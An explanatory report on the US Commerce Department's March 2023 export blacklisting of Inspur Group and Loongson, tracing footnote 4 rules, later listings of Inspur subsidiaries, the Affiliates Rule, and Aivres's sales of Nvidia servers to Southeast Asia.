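# The US export blacklisting of Inspur and Loongson in March 2023

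## The rule of 2 March 2023 and its 28 Chinese names

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, publishes the Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people. Nobody may send them goods covered by US export rules without a licence. On 2 March 2023 BIS added 37 names, 28 of them listed under China. The 28 included Inspur Group, the parent of China's largest server maker, and Loongson, a Beijing company that designs processors.

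BIS listed Inspur Group under two aliases and one address in Jinan, but listed none of its subsidiaries that day. The main server company was not added until March 2025. Twenty of the 28 names were traders, missile suppliers, genetics units and the like, not chip or AI firms. Accounts of the action often make mistakes about Inspur's subsidiaries and the makeup of the 28.

### What a listing requires

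The legal threshold for listing is fairly low. The Bureau of Industry and Security needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The March rule restated this test and the voting procedure (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). An End-User Review Committee of officials from Commerce (which chairs), State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote. It must vote unanimously to remove a name or change its entry, so one department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

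Sellers must get a licence before shipping any of the 28 Chinese names anything "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. For a buyer in China, it also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of their value. An American-made power cable that most Chinese companies can buy freely therefore needs a licence if Inspur Group is the customer. The requirement applies even if the listed party is only a middleman, and most of the usual exemptions are unavailable.

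Legally, this falls short of an embargo because sellers may still apply for a licence. Each entry on the list states how BIS will treat applications. For Inspur Group and Loongson, the policy is a presumption of denial, which means applicants should expect a refusal. The same rule sets a stricter "policy of denial" for three companies that BIS linked to Russia's military. It is harder to say how often BIS refuses licences in practice. Radio Free Asia's *US blacklists 28 more Chinese firms* (2023) describes licences for listed firms as rare or non-existent. But it also reports that, at a hearing two days before the rule, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials had wrongly allowed $23 billion in exports to blacklisted firms. *The U.S. Adds 28 Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist* (Zou, 2023) reports that Alan Estevez, the under secretary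 in charge of BIS, told the same hearing that 69.9% of all licence applications involving China were approved in fiscal 2022. That figure includes applications to supply unlisted buyers, so it does not show the approval rate for listed companies such as Inspur.

The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers, while separate rules restrict particular products, a difference that matters for Inspur. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created product classes 3A090, for chips above certain performance limits, and 4A090, for computers and assemblies that contain such chips. Sending either to China has required a licence since 21 October 2022, whoever the buyer is, and BIS presumes denial for most applications. The rule also added an end-use control on many goods headed for a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined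 as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

Sellers of top AI chips already needed a licence to supply any company in China before BIS listed Inspur Group, so the listing changed little for those chips. It mainly affected goods below the limits, such as ordinary processors, memory, network cards and software. Unlisted companies in China could still buy those goods, and unlisted companies outside China could also buy top chips that were not bound for China.

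BIS has since revised the product rules. *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a Bureau of Industry and Security table of the controls on foreign-made goods, shows that the AI chip rule by then covered a much longer list of countries. The rule also covered equipment containing such chips if it was bound for any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, so it now depends partly on the buyer too.

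### Footnote 4 and goods made abroad

An ordinary listing leaves a gap because a chip made in a Taiwanese factory with no American parts is usually not subject to the EAR, even if American machines made it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used the Entity List to close this gap in May 2020, against the telecoms company Huawei. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) tied a control on certain foreign-made goods to a footnote on Huawei's entry. Footnote 4, which BIS created in the October 2022 rule, applies the same idea to advanced computing. BIS attached it to 28 Chinese entities that were already on the list (the March 2023 rule also has 28 Chinese names, but this is a coincidence and the two sets do not overlap). BIS said it did this because many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made in factories elsewhere.

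The mechanism is the foreign direct product rule. A "direct product" is something made directly with a given technology or piece of software. Under footnote 4, a foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions, one on how it was made and one on where it is going.

For example, a Japanese company might design a simple controller chip and have a Taiwanese factory make it. The chip passes the first test if it is the direct product of certain kinds of US-controlled technology or software for electronics, computing, telecoms or information security, such as a controlled chip-design program. It also passes if the factory itself, or even one piece of equipment essential to production (including testing equipment), is the direct product of American technology or software of those kinds.

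The second test concerns what the seller knows. The chip meets it if the Japanese company knows that a footnote 4 entity is a party to the deal, for instance as purchaser or end-user. The chip also meets it if the company knows that the chip will go into, or help to make, any part or equipment that such an entity produces, buys or orders. Suppose the Japanese company sells its chips to a circuit-board maker in Malaysia and knows that Inspur Group has ordered the boards. The chips then meet both tests. Although they have never been in the United States, the Japanese company needs a US licence to ship them and should expect to be refused.

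If an unlisted Chinese company had ordered the boards, the chip would fail the second test and could be shipped without a licence. It would also fail if the customer were on the Entity List without a footnote, as 22 of the 28 Chinese names were. Footnote 4 has no performance threshold, so it applies equally to a controller worth a few cents and a graphics processor.

### The 28 names

The March rule added 37 entities under 38 entries, because BIS listed Nanjing Jiuding, a refrigeration equipment company, under both China and Pakistan. Of the 38 entries, 28 were under China, four under Pakistan, three under Burma and one each under Belarus, Russia and Taiwan. The Chinese names fall into six groups according to the ground BIS gave for listing them.

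| Stated ground | Names under China | Treatment of licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Military modernisation, with footnote 4 (6) | 4Paradigm; Inspur Group; Loongson; Wuxi Institute of Advanced Technology; Qingdao National Laboratory of Marine Science and Technology; National Research Center for Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology | Presumption of denial |
| Military modernisation, without footnote 4 (2) | Suzhou Centec Communications; Suzhou Centec Technology | Presumption of denial |
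| Supplying or trying to supply a sanctioned Iranian entity (6) | AIF Global Logistics; Aispeed Industry; Arttronix International; Galaxy Electronics; Jotrin Electronics; Korchina Logistics | Presumption of denial |
| Ballistic missile programmes (5) | Baoding Giant; Baoding Shimaotong; Gaobeidian Kaituo; Luo Dingwen; Rayscience Optoelectronics | Under the EAR's missile provisions |
| Unsafeguarded nuclear and missile-related activities (6) | Beijing Zhengyuan Chuangshi; Hongtai Electric; Liang Ping Huang; Nanjing Colpak; Nanjing Jiuding; Sunton Tech Hong Kong | Under the EAR's nuclear and missile provisions |
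| Genetic data, with risks of surveillance and military use (3) | BGI Research; BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong); Forensic Genomics International | Case by case for some goods, presumption of denial for the rest |

Only the eight names in the top two rows have much to do with chips, AI or computing. Even that count includes a marine science laboratory, because of its supercomputers, and the two Centec companies, which design chips for network switches. Judging by their names, several of the Iran group seem to trade in electronic parts, but BIS listed them for dealing with one Iranian customer, Paradazan System Namad Arman. Two of the 28, Luo Dingwen and Liang Ping Huang, are people.

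Press coverage tended to simplify the grounds for the listings. Citing Bloomberg, Li's *U.S. targets 28 Chinese Entities, including chip maker Loongson* gives military modernisation as the ground for the whole group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own press release, *Commerce Adds 37 to Entity List for Unsafeguarded Nuclear and Missile-Related Activities* (2023), added to the confusion by counting eighteen Chinese entities under military modernisation and Iran together, where the rule names fourteen. The release's four groups add up to 41 with the eighteen, but to the 37 in its title if fourteen is used instead. The rule's figure is therefore the one to trust, although Radio Free Asia repeated the eighteen.

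### The ground for Inspur and Loongson

BIS gave a single shared reason for listing the six names with footnote 4, "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" in support of China's military modernisation. The rule contains no evidence of this for Inspur Group or Loongson, and mentions no goods, dates or military customer. BIS gave more detail about other companies. In the same rule, it said that the Centec companies had sought American goods for programmes of the People's Liberation Army and had served other customers on the Entity List, and that one of them advertised military uses for its products. Three months earlier, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave footnote 4 to a group that included a unit of the chip designer Cambricon, it described them as major AI chip entities that belonged to, or had close ties with, government organisations supporting the military.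 It gave no such description of Inspur or Loongson. The statute behind the list exempts these rules from advance notice and public comment, so nobody outside government could test the charge before the listings took effect.

Beijing's reply was just as general. Asked about BGI and Inspur on 3 March, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of cracking down on Chinese companies "under false pretexts", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2023* (2023). The Commerce Ministry promised unspecified measures to protect the companies and urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices", as CGTN's *China opposes U.S. blacklisting Chinese entities with export control* (2023) reported.

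### Were the six chosen for supercomputers and servers?

BIS's reason for grouping these six is therefore a matter of inference. It plausibly picked them for their roles in Chinese supercomputing and server supply, though the case for this is much stronger for some of the names than for others.

It is best for the National Research Center for Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), in Wuxi. NRCPC developed Sunway TaihuLight, which uses Chinese-designed processors. The machine reached 93 petaflops and ranked first in the June 2016 list of the world's fastest supercomputers (TOP500, 2016). TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi* shows it still in 30th place in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* describes a very large AI model that NRCPC researchers built on a newer Sunway machine. In October 2022, BIS had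 already given footnote 4 to the Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight, so adding the machine's developer five months later looks like filling a gap.

The Qingdao laboratory's work with supercomputers makes its inclusion less surprising. China Daily's *Over 300 experts discuss further use of exascale supercomputing in marine exploration* (2017) reported that in April 2017 the laboratory hosted a forum of more than 300 experts on using exascale machines, which perform a quintillion calculations a second, for marine science. Xinhua's *China launches exascale supercomputer prototype* (2018) named the laboratory as one of three developers of a Sunway prototype, alongside NRCPC and the supercomputing centre in Jinan.

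The laboratory was also an Inspur customer. TOP500's *Qingdao National Laboratory for Marine Science and Technology* lists two systems there, from 2016 and 2018. Inspur supplied both, with Intel processors, and the second also had Nvidia V100 chips. This direct commercial tie between two of the six names involves American chips, but it is not evidence of military use. Even the larger machine had a theoretical peak of under 2 petaflops, far below the 100 at which BIS's definition of a supercomputer begins.

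Inspur's role as a server supplier is well supported. Chinese analysts cited in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist* credited it with more than half of the AI servers in the Chinese market. Loongson, a processor designer, is less clearly tied to supercomputers, since processors matter to computing in general. The case for linking the Wuxi Institute of Advanced Technology to supercomputers rests on little more than its name and its location in the same city as NRCPC, and the rule does not describe its work.

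4Paradigm fits worst because it is an AI company whose business is mainly software, and nothing in the rule connects it with a supercomputer or a server maker. Its presence suggests that BIS was also thinking about AI more broadly. The history of footnote 4 supports this, since the first 28 entities to receive it included the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu as well as seven national supercomputing centres.

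The supercomputing reading later gained some support for Inspur. In March 2025, BIS listed six of the group's subsidiaries for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. This makes the same motive more likely for the parent's listing in 2023 but does not establish it, because the stated reason came two years later and concerned other companies in the group. It has no bearing on Loongson or 4Paradigm.

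## Inspur's server company, left off the list until March 2025

Inspur's servers come from Inspur Electronic Information, also called IEIT Systems, which trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange and earns about 99% of its revenue from servers and their parts. When BIS listed the parent in March 2023, Inspur ranked third in the world for servers, according to third-quarter 2022 figures from the research firm IDC cited in the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia, AMD grapple with latest US curbs on China’s Inspur*. In its annual report for 2023, published under its Chinese short name as 浪潮信息's *2023年年度报告* (2024), the company claimed second place worldwide and first place in China, citing IDC and another research firm, Gartner.

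Its share of the Chinese AI server market is harder to determine. According to IDC figures in Zhitong Finance's *IDC* (2024), China's 2023 market for accelerated servers, meaning servers with GPUs or other AI chips, was worth $9.4 billion, about double the year before. Inspur ranked first by sales and, together with H3C and Nettrix, took nearly 70% of the market, so its own share was at least about 23%. These figures are consistent with the "more than half" that Chinese analysts claimed in March 2023, but do not confirm it.

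Intel was a major supplier to Inspur, which also ran joint ventures in China with two other American companies, IBM and Cisco, according to DatacenterDynamics. Nvidia had called Inspur "critical to bringing the latest AI technologies to all of our customers". Inspur last named its main suppliers in its annual report for 2019, when Nvidia ranked second with nearly 8% of purchases, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce.

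The US government had also acted against Inspur twice before. In 2020 the Pentagon named it as a company linked to the Chinese military, and Intel briefly stopped selling it chips, resuming once it was clear that the Pentagon's list carried no sanctions. In 2021 President Biden banned Americans from investing in Inspur. The Entity List was the first of the three measures to restrict sales to the company.

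### What the 2023 entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed only the server company's parent, and until September 2025 it treated a listed company and its subsidiaries as separate parties. BIS told exporters in its guidance that the obligations of a listing do not "per se" apply to subsidiaries, parents or sister companies, because these are legally distinct. DatacenterDynamics was therefore wrong about the server company when it wrote in March 2023 that all of Inspur's relationships with American suppliers would have to go on hold.

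If an American company wanted to sell network cards to Inspur Electronic Information in April 2023, BIS encouraged it to check two things. The first was whether the buyer was a separate legal entity from Inspur Group. A branch or operating division would have counted as part of the group, but a company with its own shareholders and stock exchange listing plainly did not. The second was whether the cards would end up with Inspur Group. If the server company was buying as an agent or front for its parent, the sale would probably break the law even though the buyer was not on the list. Footnote 4 extended this second check to foreign-made parts. A seller who was still unsure could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

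BIS also requires sellers to look into certain "red flags" before shipping. The current version of its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) includes among these a name similar to a listed party's and an address shared with one. The server company's name was an obvious example of the first. On 28 March 2023, less than four weeks after the listing, its shareholders approved a new registered address in Jinan. The annual report records the move but gives no reason.

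The guidance was fairly clear, but suppliers did not treat the matter as settled. On 6 March, executives from Nvidia and AMD faced questions about Inspur at an investor conference, and AMD said it was seeking clarification. The next day a Commerce Department spokesman said that the department "is reviewing" the Inspur entry and would update it as appropriate, the South China Morning Post reported. That probably did not reassure suppliers, since it suggested that a sale that was lawful that week might need a licence the next. BIS did not add the server company to the list until two years later, in March 2025.

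### What it could buy from Nvidia, and what it bought

Between March 2023 and March 2025, Inspur Electronic Information could buy the same Nvidia products as any unlisted company in China. The product-based controls required a licence for Nvidia's best chips, but Inspur Electronic Information could lawfully buy the slower versions that Nvidia designed for China. These were the A800 and H800 until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and later the H20. The company could also buy network cards, software and less powerful GPUs.

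There is little direct evidence that it did so. The company no longer names its suppliers. When BIS listed the subsidiaries in 2025, Reuters could not immediately determine whether American companies had kept supplying them, and Nvidia declined to comment.

The indirect evidence is much stronger. In 浪潮信息's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the annual report for 2024, three unnamed suppliers account for 72% of purchases, or about 92 billion yuan, up from 58% for the top three the year before. One would expect a company buying expensive processors to spend this much with so few suppliers. GPU machines also made up 92% of China's accelerated server market in 2023, and Inspur led that market.

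The server company very likely went on using Nvidia chips in large numbers after the 2023 listing. The best clue is a stockbroker's note, *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气*, in which Chen and Liu (2025) blamed a slight fall in sales in the third quarter of 2025 mainly on the affair over an alleged security "backdoor" in Nvidia's H20. That explanation makes sense only if servers with the H20 were a large part of the company's business. Some of the chips may have come through distributors, or from customers who bought their own and paid Inspur to build the machines.

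### Why revenue does not measure the effect

The results below are from the company's annual reports, including the summary for 2025 (浪潮信息, 2026). The percentage changes use the company's restated figures.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Units sold | Share of revenue from overseas | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6 | +3.7% | 1.58 million | 13% | 2.09 |
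| 2023 | 65.9 | −5.4% | 1.26 million | 14% | 1.78 |
| 2024 | 114.8 | +74.2% | 1.26 million | 30% | 2.29 |
| 2025 | 164.8 | +43.3% | – | – | 2.41 |

Several other things were changing at the same time, so the figures are not enough to conclude that the 2023 listing did a little damage for a year and then none.

One reason revenue rose was that the average server sold for more. The company sold almost exactly the same number of servers in 2024 as in 2023, but revenue per server rose from about 52,000 yuan to about 91,000. AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones, but most of the money goes to the chip suppliers, and gross margin fell from 9.9% to 6.8%. Revenue therefore rose much faster than the amount of business the company was doing.

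Demand was also booming, and a company can lose a great deal to export controls and still grow if its market is doubling. In 2023 Inspur's total revenue fell while Chinese spending on accelerated servers rose by 104%. The revenue figures can't show whether the listing contributed to the fall, because most of the servers Inspur sold that year were probably ordinary ones, for which demand may have been weak, and the product controls of October 2022 were holding back every Chinese server maker.

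Half of the growth came from outside China, where revenue rose from 9.5 billion yuan in 2023 to 34.1 billion in 2024. The volume of American parts that the company wanted and could not get would be a better measure of the listing's effect, but nobody has published it.

### The argument over naming the subsidiaries

Three leading House Republicans thought BIS had left an obvious gap. They responded to the Commerce Secretary's request for more money for BIS in a 2023 joint statement, *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They wanted reforms first, including adding the subsidiaries of Inspur and of the genetics company BGI to the Entity List.

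On 7 December 2023 McCaul published a longer critique. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) summarises its findings: BIS put business ahead of national security, routinely ignored other departments, and approved most applications to supply companies on the Entity List. McCaul wanted BIS to define "presumption of denial" and to apply a policy of denial to all China-bound items controlled for national security reasons.

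Most of these complaints concern licences, so they don't apply to the server company, which needed no licence for ordinary goods. According to Asia Times, the committee also urged BIS that month to trace the ownership of sanctioned firms, a demand more relevant to the company.

There was also a reasonable case for a narrow listing. The server company's purchases came to about 63 billion yuan in 2023, close to $9 billion. Under a wider listing, its American suppliers stood to lose their share of that, much of it for parts that other Chinese companies could still buy freely. A narrow listing also gives exporters legal certainty, since they can check a name against a list in seconds, while tracing who owns a foreign company may take weeks and still fail. And the legal test for a listing requires specific facts about the party, which BIS may not yet have had for each subsidiary.

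The certainty argument is weaker than it looks, given what Nvidia and AMD did in the first week of March 2023. The cost argument conflicts with the reason for the listing. BIS accused Inspur Group of acquiring American goods for the Chinese military, but it restricted the holding company and not the server company, which presumably bought most of Inspur's American goods.

### The rule of 25 March 2025

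The Bureau of Industry and Security added six Inspur companies in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025): the server company, Inspur Electronic Information; its Beijing unit; two Hong Kong companies; Inspur Software; and Inspur Taiwan. Aivres, Inspur's American company, is not among them. The server company's entry has eight aliases and 19 addresses. One alias is "Wave Electronic Information Industry", a literal translation of its Chinese name.

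In the rule, BIS accused the six of helping to develop military supercomputers, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for Chinese government or military projects. This is more specific than its charge against the parent in 2023, but BIS again identified no machine, purchase or date.

All six Inspur companies received footnote 4 and a policy of denial. The same rule gave the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence only a presumption of denial, so BIS was deliberately harder on Inspur. BIS also listed Nettrix, so two of the three largest sellers in China's accelerated server market were added on the same day. Goods already on their way to port on 25 March could still go ahead without a licence if they left by 24 April.

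The listing did not stop the company's growth. Revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was up 165% on a year earlier, according to 浪潮信息's *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), but only the last week of that quarter came after the rule. Revenue rose 36% year on year in the second quarter, fell 1% in the third and rose 39% in the fourth.

Stockpiling explains part of this. The company doubled its inventory during 2024 to 40.6 billion yuan and attributed that year's weak cash flow to building up stock. But that was only about four and a half months' supply at the 2024 rate of sales, and the company sold 118 billion yuan of goods in the last nine months of 2025. It must have found a lot of new supply after BIS listed it. Chinese chips, middlemen and customers' own processors are all possible sources, but the accounts do not show how much came from each.

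The gap of 2023 may also have reappeared one level down, among Inspur Electronic Information's own subsidiaries. The largest by revenue, Jinan Dongfang Lianhe, makes and sells computers. It reported revenue of 43.7 billion yuan in 2024, though this may include sales within the group. BIS did not name it in March 2025. A seller who knew that goods were going on to the listed parent would still need a licence, but the subsidiary's own purchases fell under the old guidance about legally distinct companies. There is no public evidence that it bought American parts in this way.

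The company did lose ground to the wider market in 2025, when world server revenue grew by 80.4%, almost twice as fast as Inspur's, according to IDC figures in DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *IDC says global server revenue hits USD $444.1 billion* (2026). But much of the world's spending went on machines with top Nvidia chips, which no company in China could buy without a licence, so the controls on those chips probably explain more of the difference than the listing does.

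Revenue fell 24.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Inspur Electronic Information Industry (000977) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. But first-half revenue rose 5.2% to 84.4 billion yuan, according to 0dev's *Inspur Information H1 2026 Net Profit Surges 269.59% to 2.95 Billion RMB*. The half-year profit was larger than the profit for all of 2025, so the company's margins were much better.

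### The Affiliates Rule

Naming subsidiaries one at a time is slow, and a listed company can set up new ones faster than BIS can find them. BIS gave this as its reason for the Affiliates Rule, which it published as *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). From 29 September 2025, any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies, directly or indirectly, fell under the same restrictions as its listed owners. The Treasury Department had long applied a similar test in its financial sanctions.

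The rule made exporters, rather than BIS, responsible for finding out who owned their customers. Exporters were liable for an unlawful shipment even if they had made an honest mistake. BIS conceded that checking ownership could take longer than checking names, especially when a listed company was privately held, and that the government's screening list would no longer be complete.

The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and restored the old guidance on subsidiaries. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

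The rule would not have covered Inspur's server company in 2023 anyway, because Inspur Group owns only about a third of it. 浪潮信息 reported that at the end of 2025 the group held 32.12% directly and 0.39% through a wholly owned subsidiary, or 32.51% in all. The rule adds up the stakes of all blacklisted owners, but even the ten largest shareholders together held less than 40%, short of the 50% threshold. Inspur Group controls the company because the remaining shares are so widely spread, and a rule based on ownership does not cover that kind of control.

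Under the rule, a large minority stake is only a red flag, as are overlapping boards. The server company has shown both. In April 2026 its board nominated the head of Inspur Group's finance department as a director. An exporter who noticed these red flags would have had to investigate further, but could still have shipped without a licence if the goods were not going on to the parent. BIS kept the power to list companies below the 50% threshold by name and asked for comments on whether to lower it. Because Inspur Group owns less than half of Inspur Electronic Information, the restrictions could apply to the server company automatically only if BIS named it.

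The rule would make more difference to the server company's subsidiaries. If the rule's suspension ends in January, any foreign subsidiary at least half owned by the server company, possibly including Jinan Dongfang Lianhe, would be restricted without BIS having to name it, because the server company is now on the list itself.

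## Aivres, Inspur's American company, and its Nvidia servers

None of these measures has covered Aivres, an Inspur server maker in San Jose, California. It buys Nvidia's best chips, builds them into AI servers and exports many of the servers to Southeast Asia, where Chinese technology firms have been among the final users.

Aivres was called Inspur Systems until 2023. BIS put Inspur Group on its export blacklist in March of that year. In August, Inspur Electronic Information's half-year report called its wholly owned American distribution unit Aivres Systems, according to a chronology in Asia Times. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the offices and staff stayed the same.

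The timing suggests that the listing prompted the new name, since "Inspur Systems" would have made sellers wary. But the change made no legal difference, because the company was not on the list under either name.

### Who owns Aivres

In March 2025 WireScreen, a firm that compiles Chinese corporate records, described Aivres as wholly owned by Inspur Electronic Information, as the 2023 half-year report had. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal gave Inspur's stake as one third, but later articles differ on which company the stake is in. Asia Times took it to be Aivres itself, while PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says it is Aivres's parent company.

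If PC Gamer is right, most of the conflict goes away. Inspur Group owns 32.5% of Inspur Electronic Information, so the Journal and WireScreen may well have been describing the same ownership chain, in which the group owns about a third of the server company and the server company owns all of Aivres.

Some Chinese commentators, however, say that Aivres no longer belongs to the server company. A columnist on the financial site Eastmoney.com said it had changed from a subsidiary to a sister company. Others claim that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres. Asia Times reported both claims and noted that those making the Greatwall claim cited no official announcement. The columnist produced no document either. The server company's annual report for 2023 no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations, which gives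 some indirect support for a change of ownership, but a company might also leave out a politically awkward subsidiary that it still owned.

These accounts would lead to different results under a 50% ownership test. If Inspur Electronic Information owns all of Aivres, Aivres would have met the test since March 2025, when BIS listed Inspur Electronic Information. If Inspur's only stake is a third of Aivres, Aivres would not meet it unless other listed companies owned enough to bring the total to 50%. A sister company would meet the test if Inspur Group owned at least half of it, but not if Greatwall owned it outright.

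The Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres even if the suspension ended, because Aivres is an American company. The rule covers only non-US companies, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains, and Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule* includes American companies owned by listed ones among the exclusions. Aivres would be exempt even if Inspur Group owned every share, so accounts that compare the 33% figure with the 50% threshold give the wrong explanation.

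### Why Nvidia needed no licence

US export rules apply when goods leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change hands within one. None of these happens when Nvidia sells chips to a San Jose company and delivers them there. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that, according to legal experts, Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company.

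As with the server company, it could be illegal for Aivres to buy chips as an agent for Inspur Group, because the ban on buying for a blacklisted company applies worldwide, as IANS notes. If Aivres bought the chips to resell to its own customers, and Inspur only shared in the profits, the purchase was probably legal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these happened. The New York Times found that Aivres had kept working for its Chinese parent's global business. That is a reason to look at its contracts, but it does not show that Aivres made any particular purchase for Inspur.

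The next question is whether Aivres needed a licence to export the finished servers. Suppose that in 2025 it sold a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's newest, to a cloud company in Malaysia. BIS did not at that time require a licence for such servers merely because they were going to Malaysia. Aivres would have needed one if:

- the buyer, or any other party to the sale, was on the Entity List
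- the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China
- Aivres knew that the server would go on to China.

The Malaysian company would also have needed a licence to send the server to China later. But it could keep the server in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company over the internet without exporting anything. The New York Times described these rentals as a legal grey area, because they can be unlawful if the data centre is acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

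### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products in about a year, most of them from Aivres. Megaspeed was formed in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the central government and several local governments, split off its overseas business.

The New York Times traced the purchases through Malaysian import records from ImportGenius, a trade data platform. Its reporters also visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology that could not go to China without a licence. Aivres sent one of these shipments, $25.4 million worth of servers containing H800 chips, by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. The address given for Speedmatrix was a dilapidated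 storefront with a construction company's sign outside.

Megaspeed installed chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that seem to serve customers in China remotely. A human resources manager told the reporters that most of its clients were Chinese. US officials suspected that some of the chips themselves had gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. When a BIS official inspected the Malaysian data centre in September 2024, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes, which is suspicious because a company can show boxed goods to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere.

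Nvidia said its staff had visited Megaspeed several times and found no evidence of diversion. It also said Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export rules. Inspur and Aivres did not respond.

Ownership matters more for Megaspeed than for Aivres because Megaspeed is a foreign buyer, and its purchases would have been illegal without a licence if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's assurance about Megaspeed's ownership is open to doubt because C4ADS (2026), a research non-profit in Washington, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. C4ADS also reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, a longer period than the New York Times examined.

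### The Jakarta servers and INF Tech

Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304.

Aivres supplied the hardware and, according to the Journal's sources, also found Indosat a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health. Indosat went ahead with the purchase once INF Tech had signed a contract. The racks were in place at Indosat's Jakarta site by October 2025.

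Lawyers told the Journal the arrangement was legal. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, and the chips stayed in Indonesia. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers went through the same checks. Aivres again did not respond.

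According to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 chips in total. Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan goes through.

### The $5.6 billion of exports

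A New York Times investigation of September 2026 gives the broadest estimate of the trade. Based on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, it found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including over $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Asia Times reports that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used these servers.

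The total very probably includes the Megaspeed and Indosat sales, which took place within the same period, so adding the figures together would count some servers twice. Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, gives a lower estimate from a CBS News investigation of $3 billion of Nvidia-powered servers since 2024. This figure may cover only part of the trade, so the two estimates need not conflict.

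CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. At the broadcaster's request, C4ADS looked into several of Nvidia's partners and found that RiCloud AI, which is in San Jose like Aivres, belongs to a company in Shenzhen.

### How many of the servers reached China?

There is no public proof that any Aivres server went to China, although several articles say some did. IANS wrote that the exports were diverted there from Southeast Asia. PC Gamer wrote that the Indonesian racks arrived on "Chinese shores", but they were in Jakarta. Asia Times also wrongly said the Journal had found that some of the Blackwell servers were diverted into China.

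C4ADS identified 50 shipments of smuggled Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher. For Aivres's servers, the only evidence of smuggling is officials' suspicion of Megaspeed.

The evidence for rental is much better. INF Tech's use of the Jakarta racks is the clearest case, and the ByteDance plan is another. A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia can train the same models it could train on one in Shanghai, but it does not have the hardware, and the US government can more easily cut off its access.

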